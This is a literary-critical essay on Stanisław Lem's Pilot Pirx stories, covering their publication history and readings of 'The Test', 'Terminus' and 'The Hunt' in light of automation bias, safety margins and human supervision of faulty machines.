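# Fallible robots and human judgment in Stanisław Lem's Pilot Pirx stories

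## Lem, Pilot Pirx and the stories

The Pilot Pirx stories are ten works of science fiction that the Polish writer Stanisław Lem published between 1958 and 1971. Their hero is an ordinary spaceship pilot who, in most of them, has to deal with a machine that has failed or that does something its makers never intended. The machines range from simple instruments to robots. In "The Inquest", an android that can pass for a human being sets out to prove that machines make better officers than people. Readers have often taken the series to show that human weaknesses such as doubt and slowness to act can save a crew that a faultless machine would kill.

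Lem (1921–2006) came from Lwów, Poland, now Lviv in Ukraine. The German occupation interrupted his medical studies. He was Jewish and survived under false papers, working as a car mechanic and welder, while most of his family died in the Holocaust. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław*, he moved to Kraków in 1946, took his medical degree, worked as an assistant in a scientific institute and began to publish science fiction. His best years followed the "Polish October" of 1956, a political thaw that loosened Stalinist control. In the next twelve years he published seventeen books, including the novel *Solaris* (1961) and *Summa technologiae* (1964), a long speculative survey of what engineering might one day do to life, mind and society. Nine of the ten Pirx stories belong to the same period. When he began them, he had already applied cybernetics, the study of control and feedback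 in machines and living things, to human societies in *Dialogi* (1957). *Atlas lemologiczny*, from his Polish publisher Wydawnictwo Literackie, puts his worldwide sales at more than 40 million copies in 52 languages.

Pirx is a cadet when the series opens, then a pilot, and finally a commander. He has an average mind and relies on common sense, self-control and instinct. Lem gives him no family and no first name. He smokes, likes beer and spicy food, is shy with women, and minds when people call him plain "Pirx" after he has earned the title of pilot. The guide from Wydawnictwo Literackie describes him as an ordinary, unheroic man who sometimes panics. The Kirkus review of the later stories, *More Tales of Pirx the Pilot*, calls him a former "bumbling rookie" who has become seasoned and level-headed. Both descriptions fit, since the stories follow him through most of his working life.

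Pirx's work is unglamorous. People have settled parts of the Moon and Mars, freighters and patrol ships run between them, and the romantic age of astronautics is long over. In "Pirx's Tale", as the Polish cultural website Culture.pl summarises it, a private shipowner hires pilots to haul derelict rockets, probes and satellites back to Earth. Mumps has struck down part of Pirx's crew, and the only healthy men left are a permanently drunk telegraph operator and a road engineer who signed on for the money. Pirx meets an alien ship, the first that anyone has seen, and loses it. The recorder that should have stored its course has run out of tape, and he hesitates to report the sighting by radio because he is breaking a number of regulations. No robot appears in the story, but it is relevant to Pirx's hesitations because here hesitating loses him the discovery.

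### When the stories appeared

Pirx had appeared in print by late 1958, when "The Test" ran in the October and November issues of *Młody Technik* ("Young Technician"), according to SF Encyclopedia's *Młody Technik* and BookBrainz's *Test (Lem short story, Polish)*. Some reference works wrongly give later years for his first appearance, including 1959 and 1966.

Pirx first appeared in a book in 1959, when the Kraków house Wydawnictwo Literackie printed 10,250 copies of Lem's collection *Inwazja z Aldebarana* ("Invasion from Aldebaran"). The collection includes "Test", "Patrol" and "Albatros", according to *Invasion from Aldebaran Polish WL 1959*, a page of Lemopedia, a wiki devoted to Lem. The year 1966 cannot be the date of any kind of debut, because Lemopedia's *Tales of Pirx the Pilot* lists Russian volumes from 1960, 1961, 1963 and 1965 and a Hungarian one from 1965. Its only entry for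 1966 is a Latvian translation.

| Story | Polish title | First printing | English volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Test" | "Test" | *Młody Technik*, October–November 1958 | *Tales of Pirx the Pilot* (1979) |
| "On Patrol" | "Patrol" | *Młody Technik*, January 1959 | *Tales of Pirx the Pilot* |
| "The Albatross" | "Albatros" | *Inwazja z Aldebarana*, 1959 | *Tales of Pirx the Pilot* |
| "Terminus" | "Terminus" | *Młody Technik*, February–April 1960 | *Tales of Pirx the Pilot* |
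| "The Conditioned Reflex" | "Odruch warunkowy" | *Młody Technik*, November–December 1962 | *Tales of Pirx the Pilot* |
| "The Hunt" | "Polowanie" | *Polowanie*, 1965 | *More Tales of Pirx the Pilot* (1982) |
| "The Accident" | "Wypadek" | *Polowanie*, 1965 | *More Tales of Pirx the Pilot* |
| "Pirx's Tale" | "Opowiadanie Pirxa" | *Polowanie*, 1965 | *More Tales of Pirx the Pilot* |
| "The Inquest" | "Rozprawa" | *Opowieści o pilocie Pirxie*, 1968 | *More Tales of Pirx the Pilot* |
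| "Ananke" | "Ananke" | *Bezsenność*, 1971 | *More Tales of Pirx the Pilot* |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. The 1962 date for "The Conditioned Reflex" rests on one database entry, BookBrainz's *Odruch warunkowy*. The fullest evidence for the three 1965 stories is a description by a bookseller on AbeBooks, who states that all three were new in that volume. Culture.pl also places "Pirx's Tale" in the 1965 book, and the bibliographic site Author Wars does the same for "The Hunt" on its page *The Hunt*. "The Inquest" seems to have first been printed in the 1968 collection. English readers may see it called "Dissertation", as on Culture.pl, because the Polish word *rozprawa* can mean either a court hearing or a learned treatise.

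*Młody Technik* was a popular science and technology magazine for younger readers. Poland had no science fiction magazine at the time, so *Młody Technik* published about one science fiction story an issue. Publication there may explain why several early Pirx stories are technical puzzles about finding a hidden fault. An American reviewer of the first English volume, *Tales of Pirx the Pilot*, found two of them "virtually identical" and therefore unremarkable in Kirkus Reviews.

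In 1968 Wydawnictwo Literackie collected nine of the ten Pirx stories as *Opowieści o pilocie Pirxie* ("Tales of Pirx the Pilot"). Lem published the tenth, "Ananke", three years later in *Bezsenność* ("Insomnia"), and it joined the Pirx collection in the 1973 edition, which Culture.pl calls the final canonical one. Pirx also appears in the first part of Lem's last novel, *Fiasco*, which came out in German in 1985 and in Polish in 1986. Lem leaves open whether the hero of the rest of the novel is Pirx or another man.

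Each of the two English volumes contains five of the ten stories. Louis Iribarne translated the first volume and, with Magdalena Majcherczyk, all of the second except "The Hunt", which Michael Kandel had already translated for *Mortal Engines* (1977), another selection of Lem's stories. The first volume follows the order of Pirx's career more closely than the order of publication. "The Conditioned Reflex" comes second, before "On Patrol", because Pirx is still a trainee in it, although Lem published it almost four years later.

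The subject of the series changes over time. In the stories printed through 1959, the trouble comes from equipment: a circuit, a screen, a reactor. "Terminus" (1960) is the first story centred on a robot. After 1962 Lem wrote five more stories, and in four of them Pirx has to work out why a robot or a ship's computer behaved as it did.

### Lem's opinion of the book

In a short comment on the collection on his official website, Lem.pl, Lem writes that he is "not too happy about this book", except for two or three stories. His main complaint is that together the stories resemble a *Bildungsroman*, a novel about a young person's growth to maturity, which he thought needed an epic scale and a broad social and historical background. The Pirx stories have neither. Pirx is isolated, without friends or relatives, which looks natural in one short story but artificial across ten. Lem explains that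 he had planned only one or two stories, and that after the others came unexpectedly, he could not go back and give Pirx a decent family.

So Pirx's lack of a first name and relatives began as an accident of composition, and critics who find a deliberate symbol in it should allow for that. Lem does not retract anything the stories imply about people and machines. He ends his comment by naming the two stories he still likes, "Ananke" and "Terminus". In both, a machine carries something over from particular people, a trainer's compulsion in "Ananke" and the last messages of a dead crew in "Terminus". He does not name "The Inquest", which contains the better-known duel with the android.

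### Seeing through Pirx

Pirx narrates "Pirx's Tale" himself. In the other stories, a third-person narrator reports, with few exceptions, only what Pirx sees, hears, remembers and supposes. Critics call this technique free indirect style, in which the narrator expresses a character's thoughts in the third person, often in the character's tone of voice.

In a scene from Pirx's cadet days, excerpted by Barnes & Noble, he daydreams in class about an imaginary coin that has become "sufficiently real that he could feel it bulging in his pocket". The narration follows the daydream to the cinema and then to a slot machine that pours out more money than he can carry, until his instructor interrupts with a question about what he would do on patrol. Another excerpt, on Lem.pl, follows a man floating weightless through an old ship. When he lets go of a rope, it coils up "snakelike, as if suddenly animated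 by his touch". He sees rusty tracks in the deck and infers that crews once wheeled loads along them, and the narrator adds "he guessed".

In both passages, Pirx readily imagines life in dead objects, and the narrator reports this without correcting it, apart from a small signal such as "as if". These habits matter once robots enter the stories. Suppose that a robot pauses before answering Pirx, and he senses reluctance. The reluctance is his interpretation of the pause, and a delay in the circuits would have looked the same to him. Lem does not usually show what happens inside the machine, so when a robot in these stories appears to feel fear, spite or curiosity, we can safely say only that it appears so to Pirx.

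Pirx is often right about physical causes, and the plot usually supplies proof, such as a wrecked part or a record of what the ship did. His judgments about motives are harder to check because the stories offer no such proof. In "The Accident", his companions reject his account of why a robot acted as it did, and nothing later in the story settles the disagreement. The stories also don't give readers enough evidence to be sure either that the robots have feelings or that they lack them.

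### Three terms

Pirx's situation has real counterparts in cockpits, control rooms and anywhere else a person supervises a machine that mostly runs itself. Engineers and psychologists have terms for what can go right and wrong when people do this work.

A *human in the loop* is a person who must approve, correct or stop what an automated system does. The loop is the cycle in which the system takes a reading, chooses an action, carries it out and takes a new reading. A bank clerk who has to release each payment that a program proposes is in the loop, and so is an operator who lets a machine run but keeps a hand near the switch. This works only if the person can tell what the system is about to do, has time to think about it, and has a control that stops it. Otherwise the person is responsible for the outcome but cannot influence it. Pirx has this position in only some of the stories. He is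 alone at the controls in "The Test", but in "The Albatross" and "Ananke" he watches a ship meet with disaster and can do nothing to prevent it.

A *safety margin* is spare capacity that lets a system survive an event nobody planned for. A cable that breaks at ten tonnes and normally lifts two has a margin of eight tonnes, or a safety factor of five. The spare capacity is unused on an ordinary day and may look wasteful, but it can keep the cable from breaking when the load snags. Adding a second cable would be redundancy, which means having duplicate parts or abilities that keep a system working after damage, and is one way to provide a margin. Time can also be a margin. If nobody has to act on a decision for ten minutes, somebody may notice in that time that it is wrong, so a person's slowness could protect a crew. But the same delay can be fatal if a leak needs closing at once, so whether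 delay adds to the margin or uses it up depends on the emergency.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's indication even when other evidence contradicts it. It can make people act wrongly, as when a driver follows the navigation system down a road that plainly ends at a river, or fail to act, as when a family with headaches stays indoors because the gas alarm is silent. Trusting instruments is usually sensible, since a good one is right far more often than an unaided guess. Trust becomes bias when people ignore contrary evidence they can see. A pilot in a sealed cabin has little such evidence. He learns almost everything about the outside from dials and screens, and when one of them is wrong, he may have only another instrument or his own reasoning to check it against.

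## Misleading instruments in the first stories

In "The Test", the 1958 story that introduced Pirx, the cadet can check his instruments only against one another. The story, included in the Czech edition *Příběhy pilota Pirxe* (Lem, 2018), follows his first solo flight. He must take a one-man rocket into orbit, meet two other ships, lead them in formation to the Moon, see them into orbit around it and come back. He carries a forbidden crib sheet in his left hand and loses track of it at take-off.

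The pilot of such a rocket sits inside a transparent bubble three metres across. The levers are inside with him, but the dials, screens and fuses are outside, where he can see but not touch them. The bubble is there for safety, since in an emergency it shoots clear of the rocket with the pilot inside. Pirx has learned about eight further reasons for it, none of which convinced him or his classmates.

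Pirx first hears a buzzing in his headphones, suspects a short circuit and tries to remember the regulation on fires in orbit. Then he sees a fly in the cabin, outside the bubble. The ship's computer has a spare microphone so that a pilot who has left his seat can still speak to it. Whenever the fly walks over this microphone, Pirx cannot hear the radio. The fly also settles on the radar screen, on top of the spot that marks one of the ships he is leading. He throws his flight log at it, but the log bounces off the bubble. By the time the engine fires and the acceleration presses the log into his face, there are two flies in the cabin.

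Later a cover slips off the fuses and exposes four copper conductors, seven millimetres apart, at a thousand volts. Pirx watches a fly walk along one of them and reasons that if it touched two at once, the automatic breaker would cut the current, the fly would burn, the breaker would restore the current, and he would be rid of the fly. He is wrong only about the last step. The charred body stays wedged between the conductors and goes on conducting, so the breaker cuts and restores the current over and over. The lights flash at half strength. The current is just strong enough to keep the emergency lights and reserve circuits from switching on, but too weak to run the ship.

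The automatic equipment misleads Pirx at this point. He has set a device to shut down the engine at the end of the run, four minutes away, and at first he thinks he need not worry about it. Then he realises that the device depends on the same main fuses. He wonders whether to disconnect it or leave it alone in case it works after all, then decides to switch to the emergency circuits by hand, reassuring himself that the designers thought of everything and added a proper safety factor. With two minutes left he remembers the ships behind him and radios them to carry out the manoeuvre without him. The reply warns him that he has nineteen minutes before he reaches the surface.

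The safety factor helps Pirx very little. The emergency switch is in a locked box, and the key is missing. A red lever should raise the bubble so that he can crawl out and clean the wires, but it comes out to its full length and the bubble doesn't move. He can't eject, because the Moon has no atmosphere to slow a parachute. He throws himself at the wall of the bubble and bounces back with a bloody mouth. Then he notices a lever for small corrections, which works through mechanical rods and gives a jolt of about 10 g (ten times normal weight) for a fraction of a second. He pulls it twice, although it can't brake the ship and would only bring him to the Moon sooner. The jolts knock the cinder loose, the lights steady, and the engine shuts down, as it should have done minutes before.

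It is unclear how much of this was luck, because Lem doesn't say whether Pirx pulls the lever to shake the cinder out. Pirx has just been staring at the cinder and hurling himself towards it, so he may well have meant to. But the narrator reports only his suspicion that the lever is useless, followed at once by the act. Lem has prepared for this by writing earlier that Pirx finds everything easier than words and that there is a gap between what he does and what he can put into words. At take-off, too, his hand pulls the starting lever by itself. Pirx acts here from stubbornness, strength and the habits of repeated drills, rather than by calmly questioning his instruments.

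Pirx still has to avoid hitting the Moon. With the engine off he is weightless, so he sails over his seat, hits the ceiling and can get back only by throwing the contents of his pockets behind him. He has no time to buckle the belt, so he holds it in his teeth and turns the ship as sharply as it will go. One instrument draws his predicted course beside the outline of the Moon, and the two lines almost touch. The instrument is working perfectly, but it is accurate only to seven or eight kilometres, so Pirx can't know whether he will pass three kilometres above the rocks or run into them. The acceleration blinds him. He keeps hold of the lever and counts seconds until he realizes that if he were going to crash, he would already be dead.

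### What the examiners concealed

The whole flight was a simulation. The rocket never left the ground, and the examiners let Pirx believe the flight was real. Kirkus Reviews hints at the twist by calling the trip "what he takes to be his first solo Moon flight".

The examiners had already tested Pirx's knowledge in a classroom, but they presumably had to deceive him to find out how he would behave when he expected to die. If he had known he was safe, they would have learned only how he behaved in an exercise. This motive also makes the missing key and the jammed bubble look less like bad luck. Two independent safety devices seldom fail within the same few minutes, and examiners who wanted to see what a cadet does after the approved remedies run out would have disabled these two. The fly is harder to explain as part of the test, because someone could have put it in the cabin and left the cover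 loose but could not have controlled where it walked.

The examiners saw a fairly good performance. Pirx forgot his wingmen but remembered them in time to send them on safely. He also seems to have meant to own up. In *Invaze z Aldebaranu* (Lem, 1961), the Czech version of the 1959 collection, Pirx briefly wonders in the minutes after the near miss whether he could keep quiet about the accident. He drops the idea, though for a practical reason: there is blood on the ceiling of the bubble, and a recorder has taped everything.

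The revelation that the flight was staged complicates any reading of "The Test" as a story about healthy doubt. Every screen in the cabin shows Pirx a Moon that is not there, and he believes all of them. He has even heard a rumour that the launch countdown is a sham and that the man in charge of the field fires the rockets himself by remote control, but it never occurs to him that anything else might be staged.

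Some of the figures in the story are inconsistent. Pirx's orders call for an orbit of 4 hours 26 minutes, and his takes 4 hours 29. He remembers a professor's rule that the tolerance is 0.3 per cent, gives his data to the computer to be sure, and learns that he is within the limit. But three minutes in 266 is about 1.1 per cent. In the dive, at the 45 kilometres a second Lem gives, Pirx would cover his last 1,800 kilometres in forty seconds. A force of 5 g would move him only some 40 kilometres sideways in that time, too little to miss the Moon when he is heading for its middle. These are probably Lem's slips rather than planted clues. Still, the one time Pirx asks a machine to check his work, he accepts an answer that he could have disproved with mental arithmetic.

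### A dead crew and two missing pilots

The next two stories in the English volume involve real deaths. In "The Conditioned Reflex," Pirx, still a trainee, goes to a station on the far side of the Moon where the previous crew died in unexplained circumstances. In "On Patrol," he has graduated and flies alone through remote sectors from which two pilots have not returned. He notices a strange object on his screen and follows it.

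A fault in the ship's own equipment produces the object, and it is easy to see why a competent pilot would chase it. He sees space only on screens, the screens have been right on every earlier flight, and a patrol is meant to investigate unexplained objects. In the classroom scene that opens "The Test", the instructor asks Pirx what he would do if he met an alien ship on patrol. Pirx has no idea and says that he would approach it. "Excellent," the instructor replies, and waits for more. He is teasing a daydreamer for the class's amusement, but no one in the room thinks that approaching is wrong. In "On Patrol", Pirx chases the object as the dead pilots did, and he survives because he comes to suspect the screen before the chase has taken him too far.

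A pilot can test whether a spot on the screen is a real object by turning or braking. A real object's distance and bearing should change, whereas a spot produced by a fault has no position in space. Anyone in the cabin could make this test, but it is hard to think of during a pursuit, because the pilot spends every minute looking at the thing whose existence is in question.

At the lunar station, the cause is again a hidden equipment fault, and the title of "The Conditioned Reflex" refers to the reason such a fault can kill. A conditioned reflex is a learned response that a signal alone can trigger. People who work where air can escape have to learn such responses because they may not have time to analyse a genuine alarm. As a result, they respond to a false signal in the same way and just as promptly. Better training would not have protected the crew, and might have made them quicker to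 do the wrong thing.

In both stories, Pirx survives partly because of lucky timing rather than character. He arrives after a trained crew has died, which gives him a reason the first victims lacked to distrust what he finds.

### Are these just puzzle stories?

The Kirkus reviewer thought the early stories "couldn't be closer to the most conventional concerns of Western sf". The reviewer described "The Conditioned Reflex" and "On Patrol" as smoothly written examples of "spot-the-hidden-malfunction plots" and said that only "Terminus" pointed ahead to Lem's mature work.

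This is fair as a description of how the two stories are built. Each begins with unexplained deaths, puts Pirx where the dead men were and has him find the faulty device. Lem published them almost four years apart, so he knew he was reusing the construction. Culture.pl more kindly describes the series as gradually maturing along with its hero and readers, but it also concedes that the early stories are simpler.

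The review undersells them in one respect. In an ordinary malfunction story, the broken part kills people directly, as when a valve sticks and the air runs out. A false spot on a screen is harmless until a pilot trusts it and steers by it, so an investigator would have to examine both the machine and the man to find the cause. "The Test" doesn't fit the label anyway, because it hides the exam rather than the malfunction. Pirx watches the cover fall and, as soon as the lights start flashing, sees the burnt fly between the conductors.

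The puzzle form is a bigger problem for reading the stories as evidence about people. Lem has decided in advance that the instrument is wrong, so the man who doubts it is bound to be proved right. If the object had been a ship in distress, readers would not admire a pilot who broke off the chase to question his screen and left the crew to die.

### Skill, temperament or accident

Pirx is saved partly by skill that he learned from his teachers. The rules let cadets use a computer in oral examinations, but his instructor turns the volume down until its answers are inaudible, reasoning that a computer "is human too" and can break down. Pirx, who is almost never angry with anyone, does not resent this, and he benefits from it. He knows that the conductors are seven millimetres apart because the instructor once lectured him for not knowing it.

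Skill can't be the whole explanation, though, because other men in these stories are better trained. The best cadet in "The Test" is Boerst, who is so good at mathematics that he can keep up with a computer as far as fourth roots. Pirx is sure that Boerst would have thought of the emergency switch just as fast. Pirx's teachers consider him absent-minded.

Pirx's daydreaming may be the most useful thing about him, because it has given him a good deal of practice at seeing things that are not there and then going to check. In class he imagines a coin in the pocket of an old pair of trousers. Like the object on the patrol screen, the coin does not exist, and he had known the pocket was empty until the daydream convinced him otherwise. Lem remarks that Boerst, whose parents are well off, has no need to dream about forgotten coins. Pirx's certainty fades on the way down the school stairs, but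 back in his room, after struggling with himself, he kneels at the locker, shuts his eyes and puts his hand into the pocket, which is empty.

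## "Terminus": a repair robot that taps out a dead crew's messages

In "Terminus", Pirx again goes to check on something that should not be there, and this time he finds it. He is now a captain, and his first ship is an old freighter carrying goods to settlers on Mars. Lem first published the story in book form in 1961, in *Księga robotów* ("The Book of Robots").

Pirx's ship, the Blue Star, was once famous as the Coriolanus. Nineteen years before he takes over, it flew into a swarm of meteors. Some of the crew survived in separate cabins, with wreckage between them. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, they signaled to one another by knocking in Morse code on the pipes while their air ran out. The Warsaw literary scholar Oramus (2016), in *The Uncanny Robots of Pilot Pirx*, calls the robot Terminus the only "survivor". It is a primitive machine that can plug leaks and do little else.

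The owners rebuilt the ship, and Terminus still works aboard it. The robot is "so old it was almost blind and deaf", a line Steve Zipp (2013) quotes in a blog review of the English volumes. It seals the leaking reactor and looks after the ship's mice, which are used to gauge radiation.

An excerpt on Lem.pl contains the central scene. Pirx hears hammering as he floats through the ship under its blue night-lights, and he traces it to an old pipe under the ceiling. The blows are in Morse, and by habit he reads that somebody is behind a bulkhead, there is ice everywhere, and the reactor vessel has cracked. Then somebody calls Pratt, and Pirx recognises the name of the dead crew's second pilot. He rushes towards the control room, but the pipe ends in a rusty cap, so the sound must come from the stern, where there is nobody.

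Pirx follows the pipe back through the dark holds while the messages go on. In them, Pratt is on his last bottle of oxygen, and somebody asks whether the oxygen in number seven can be transferred. The blows fade to an SOS and start again. In the reactor chamber Pirx finds Terminus slapping cement on the shielding, and the rhythm of its arms spells out the words.

Pirx shouts at Terminus to explain itself. The robot replies that it is repairing a leak of four-tenths of a roentgen per hour. When Pirx asks what it is signalling in Morse, it repeats "In Morse" in his tone of voice, adds "Not understand" and asks whether it may proceed. Pirx lets it, and the blows resume. When he blurts out a question about where Pratt is, the robot says "Don't know" while its hands tap that Pratt doesn't answer.

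Later Pirx taps his own question on the pipe and gets a frantic answer. He looks for a rational explanation, concludes that there is no point in talking with the dead like this, and decides to have the robot scrapped.

### What is answering Pirx?

The simplest explanation is that Terminus recorded the crew. The robot was in the wreck while they knocked, and Oramus attributes the match between its blows and their signals to "some freak phenomenon". The excerpt fits a recording. Terminus taps all sides of a conversation, with Simon reporting to Wayne and somebody calling Momssen over and over. It also taps details that only a record would preserve, such as a complaint about weak reception and a dozen blows that spell nothing. Pratt's situation worsens in roughly the right order, until he is "down to zero". When Pirx interrupts and then lets the robot continue, it returns, like a rewound tape,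 to the earlier news that Pratt is trapped in the sixth hold.

The remark that Pratt doesn't answer sounds like a reply to Pirx's question, but the hands had tapped it before he asked, so this may be coincidence.

The reply to Pirx's own tapping is harder to explain as a recording, because a recording can't respond. But the crew's signals were mostly calls and replies, so a brain that had stored them might produce the next call whenever it sensed knocking on the pipe, without understanding the knocking or the call. To rule this out, Pirx would need a reply containing something the dead men could not have said to one another nineteen years earlier. The reply's frantic tone proves little, since the crew's messages were already frantic.

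The answer could also mean that the crew's memories have come alive inside the robot, and TV Tropes assumes that it has picked up the dying men's personalities. If so, something like five men is still short of air and calling for help. The only good evidence for this is the reply to a new signal. But Terminus has a very simple brain and can't even understand a question about Morse. Lem also gives no mechanism by which knocking could carry a personality. The blows carry names, places and oxygen levels, and knowing that Pratt's bottle is running out isn't enough to reconstruct his mind.

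We see the robot through Pirx's eyes. It appears "senile", "clumsy" and ashamed of its disability, but Oramus warns that this may be only Pirx's impression, and possibly a wrong one. Pirx is also alone at night on a ship where he knows men suffocated. When the pipe wails under the robot's blows, it is Pirx who hears the sound as "at times verging on a prolonged human cry".

But projection can't account for the letters. A frightened man may hear grief in a rhythm, but not who is in which hold or how much oxygen is left. Even if Pirx knew the names from reports of the disaster, the blows would have had to form sentence after sentence by chance. A recording explains the words, and projection explains most of the feeling. Only the answer to his question requires anything more, and a recording triggered by knocking might explain that too. I would not call this proof, since no one in the story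 opens the robot's brain to check.

### Freud and the iron madman

Oramus reads the story through Sigmund Freud's essay "The Uncanny". Freud noticed that the German word *heimlich* can mean both "familiar" and "hidden", and that the second meaning brings it close to its opposite, *unheimlich*, or "uncanny". On this account, dolls and automata are frightening because they blur the line between the living and the dead. Oramus finds the scenery of a horror story in "Terminus", with its gigantic empty ship, rusty machinery and dusty pilots' seats. Lem sets this in an otherwise rational universe and shows it through a man of common sense. The robot fits Freud's definition, since the dead crew's hidden messages come out in the noise of a routine repair.

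Oramus diagnoses Terminus with repetition-compulsion, the urge to go through a distressing event again and again, which is probably a symptom of post-traumatic neurosis. Freud wrote that accident victims return to the accident in their dreams and wake in a fresh fright. In the story, Pirx angrily calls the robot "an iron madman".

The comparison fits the robot's behaviour well, since that behaviour is repetitive, involuntary and outside its awareness. Freud also described patients who act out a forgotten event without knowing that they are repeating it, and these patients resemble Terminus more than the dreamers do. But Freud's dreamers wake up afraid, whereas Terminus politely asks to get on with its work. Oramus writes that the robot has to relive "painful memories", but the warning that Pirx may be wrong about its shame also applies to its pain. The crew suffocated, but Terminus needed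 no air, and nothing it says aloud suggests that it minded.

Kobielska's *Kryptonimy i echa* reviews a book by Agnieszka Gajewska that treats Lem's prose, including his science fiction, as disguised memory of the war and the Holocaust. The robot in "Terminus" would suit this reading, as a witness that carries the last words of the dead and cannot talk about them. This is only a conjecture, however, and Lem himself named a literary source for the story.

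### Grabiński's ghosts

According to Oramus, Lem told the interviewer Stanisław Bereś that he had the tales of Stefan Grabiński in mind when he wrote his early science fiction, especially "Terminus". Grabiński (1887–1936) was a Polish writer of horror stories, many about haunted railways. Kukulak (2025), in *Przedwieczni z gwiezdnego płomienia*, adds that Lem wrote a reverent preface to a volume of Grabiński's tales and was particularly proud of "Terminus" because it had ghosts in it.

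Kukulak says that Lem built the story on a spiritualist motif. Spiritualists believed the living could talk with the dead, who supposedly answered questions at séances by knocking. Pirx does much the same when he knocks on the pipe and waits. Lem replaces the medium with a repair robot that, like a medium in a trance, doesn't know what it is passing on.

Lem distinguished science fiction from horror with a theory that Kukulak traces to the French critic Roger Caillois. In science fiction, one set of laws governs the whole invented world. Horror begins when something breaks laws that had seemed eternal. By this standard, "Terminus" is science fiction as long as a recording can explain the knocking. The story reaches the border with horror when Pirx's question gets an answer, and Lem takes it no further.

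### Checking a robot that does its job

Terminus doesn't know that it carries the dead crew's messages, which its makers never put there. Questioning it is useless, because it truthfully answers that it is repairing a leak and doesn't understand the question about Morse. Inspecting its work wouldn't help either, since an engineer could examine every seam, measure the radiation and count the mice, and find everything in order. In "On Patrol", turning the ship would expose the false spot, but no similar test of the robot's work would reveal anything.

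Pirx learns of the messages only because the robot happens to be working beside a pipe that carries the sound to him, and he knows Morse. The robot somehow picked up the messages in the wreck. Nobody trained it to tap them out, whereas the ship's computer in "Ananke" gets a trait from its trainer.

The tapping may not matter if the robot seals the leaks. That work is valuable, because at four-tenths of a roentgen per hour, a person standing by the reactor would reach today's usual yearly limit for radiation workers in about five hours. The tapping does no visible harm, and Lem never shows the robot neglecting a leak because of it.

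The robot's tapping could be dangerous in another accident. The pipe looks to Pirx like an old emergency line, and the previous crew used it to call for help. If a man on the Blue Star were trapped behind a bulkhead and started knocking, shipmates who knew about Terminus might ignore him, while those who didn't might waste time on Pratt's old calls, as Pirx did. A captain also can't find out what else the robot took in while it lay in the wreck, or whether another disaster would bring it out.

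Kirkus Reviews complained that the story "barely begins to explore" what Lem later discovered about man-made intelligence. But Terminus has hardly any intelligence, and that makes the problem worse, because an owner might expect surprises from the later robots in the series, which have complex brains, but not from a machine that mixes cement.

### Why Pirx has it scrapped

Terminus is decrepit, it is doing something nobody ordered, and its tapping could confuse a rescue, so there are reasons to scrap it. But a prudent captain would want specialists to examine it before anyone melted it down, because it is the only evidence of how a simple robot came to store a dead crew's messages. Other ships may have old robots that went through accidents, and once Terminus is gone, nobody can compare them with it.

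If the voices are a recording, scrapping the robot is a mercy only to the people who have to listen. If they are something like living minds, scrapping it would end nineteen years of agony that no rescuer can relieve, since there is no cabin to open and no oxygen to bring. But Pirx would also be killing the crew a second time without asking them, although he has just found a way to ask. The case for mercy is therefore strongest if the least likely explanation is true, and even then the decision may not be his to make.

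Scrapping Terminus is an evasion, because it stops the knocking without settling what it was. Kelvin, the hero of Lem's *Solaris*, from the same years, faces a similar choice when he meets a copy of his dead lover Harey. According to the critic Jerzy Jarzębski, whom Kukulak quotes, Kelvin first sees her as a ghoul out of a horror story and sends her off into orbit. Later he sees her as a woman risen from the grave who demands love and amends for past wrongs. Pirx never comes to see the voices in the pipe in this second way.

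Pirx seems uneasy about this. At the end of the story, in a passage Zipp quotes, he thinks about the innocence of machines, which people made accomplices in their mad adventures by giving them intelligence. He thinks of the golem, the artificial servant of Jewish legend that turns on its maker, and calls the myth of the rebellious machine "a fiction invented by the guilty for the sake of self-exoneration". These are odd thoughts for a man who has condemned a robot that never rebelled. People sent out the Coriolanus and put the rebuilt wreck and its robot back into service, and the robot is punished for it.

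Pirx may have acted partly out of prudence and mercy, but afterwards he behaves as if he suspects himself of evasion. Five years later, in "The Accident", Lem writes that Pirx's conscience about such machines was not quite clean, perhaps since his time commanding the Coriolanus.

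## "The Hunt": a damaged robot and the men sent to destroy it

The Setaur, a mining robot on the Moon in "The Hunt" (1965), also keeps working after an accident, but it has a laser. A meteor hits a storehouse and destroys part of the robot's brain, leaving its body and mechanical skills intact. From then on it fires at anything that moves. The job of stopping it falls to some astronauts who happen to be staying at a lunar hotel, including Pirx, by now a commander.

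The Setaur still speaks, but only in strings of disjointed jargon, so the hunters can't reason with it. It is also stronger and faster than they are. Oramus diagnoses "a kind of robotal paranoia", while an earlier essay, Oramus (2006), in *Czy androidy marzą o pilocie Pirxie?* ("Do Androids Dream of Pilot Pirx?"), uses the word "schizophrenia", with the quotation marks in the original. The clinical terms add little to the observation that the Setaur treats everything as an enemy and talks nonsense.

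### A brain with spare capacity

A meteor strike on the brain would disable most machines, but the Setaur survives because one part of its brain can take over the work of another. This redundancy makes sense in a mining robot on the Moon, where meteors fall and repair shops are few, though the hunters curse it. The surviving parts of the brain run the legs and the laser as well as ever, but, as Oramus puts it, they follow a deviant programme that people can't understand.

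Some invented figures show how a feature meant for safety can have this effect. Suppose that a robot has separate circuits for moving, for aiming and for telling a person from a threat, and that each independently has an even chance of surviving a heavy blow. One blow in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) then leaves a dangerous robot, which can move and aim but can't tell a person from a threat. Now suppose that the designers install three copies each of the moving and aiming circuits. Each ability is lost only if all three copies fail, so it survives seven times in eight, and nearly two blows in five (0.875 × 0.875 × 0.5) leave a dangerous robot. If the designers also install three copies of the judgment circuit, the figure drops to about one in ten (0.875 × 0.875 × 0.125), so redundancy adds danger here mainly when it protects movement and aim better than judgment.

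Another remedy would be to wire the laser so that it can't fire unless the judgment circuits are working. A similar dependence on the main fuses nearly kills Pirx in "The Test", but in a robot with a laser it would be an advantage. The mine's owners might well refuse, because the robot would stop after every hard knock. The wiring would also fail to protect against the worst kind of damage, which the Setaur seems to have, in which the judgment circuits keep giving answers, but wrong ones.

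### In the Setaur's place

Pirx is the only hunter who looks for logic in the robot's behaviour. In a passage that Oramus quotes, he asks himself what he would do if he were the Setaur and is alarmed at once, because "he was certain that he – in his place – would attack".

Chess players imagine the position from their opponent's side, and this works against a computer as well as a person because the position leaves only a few good moves, whoever is playing. Pirx can reason the same way about the robot, which is faster than any of the men closing in on it. He only needs to assume that it is trying to survive and roughly understands its situation, not to know whether it feels fear.

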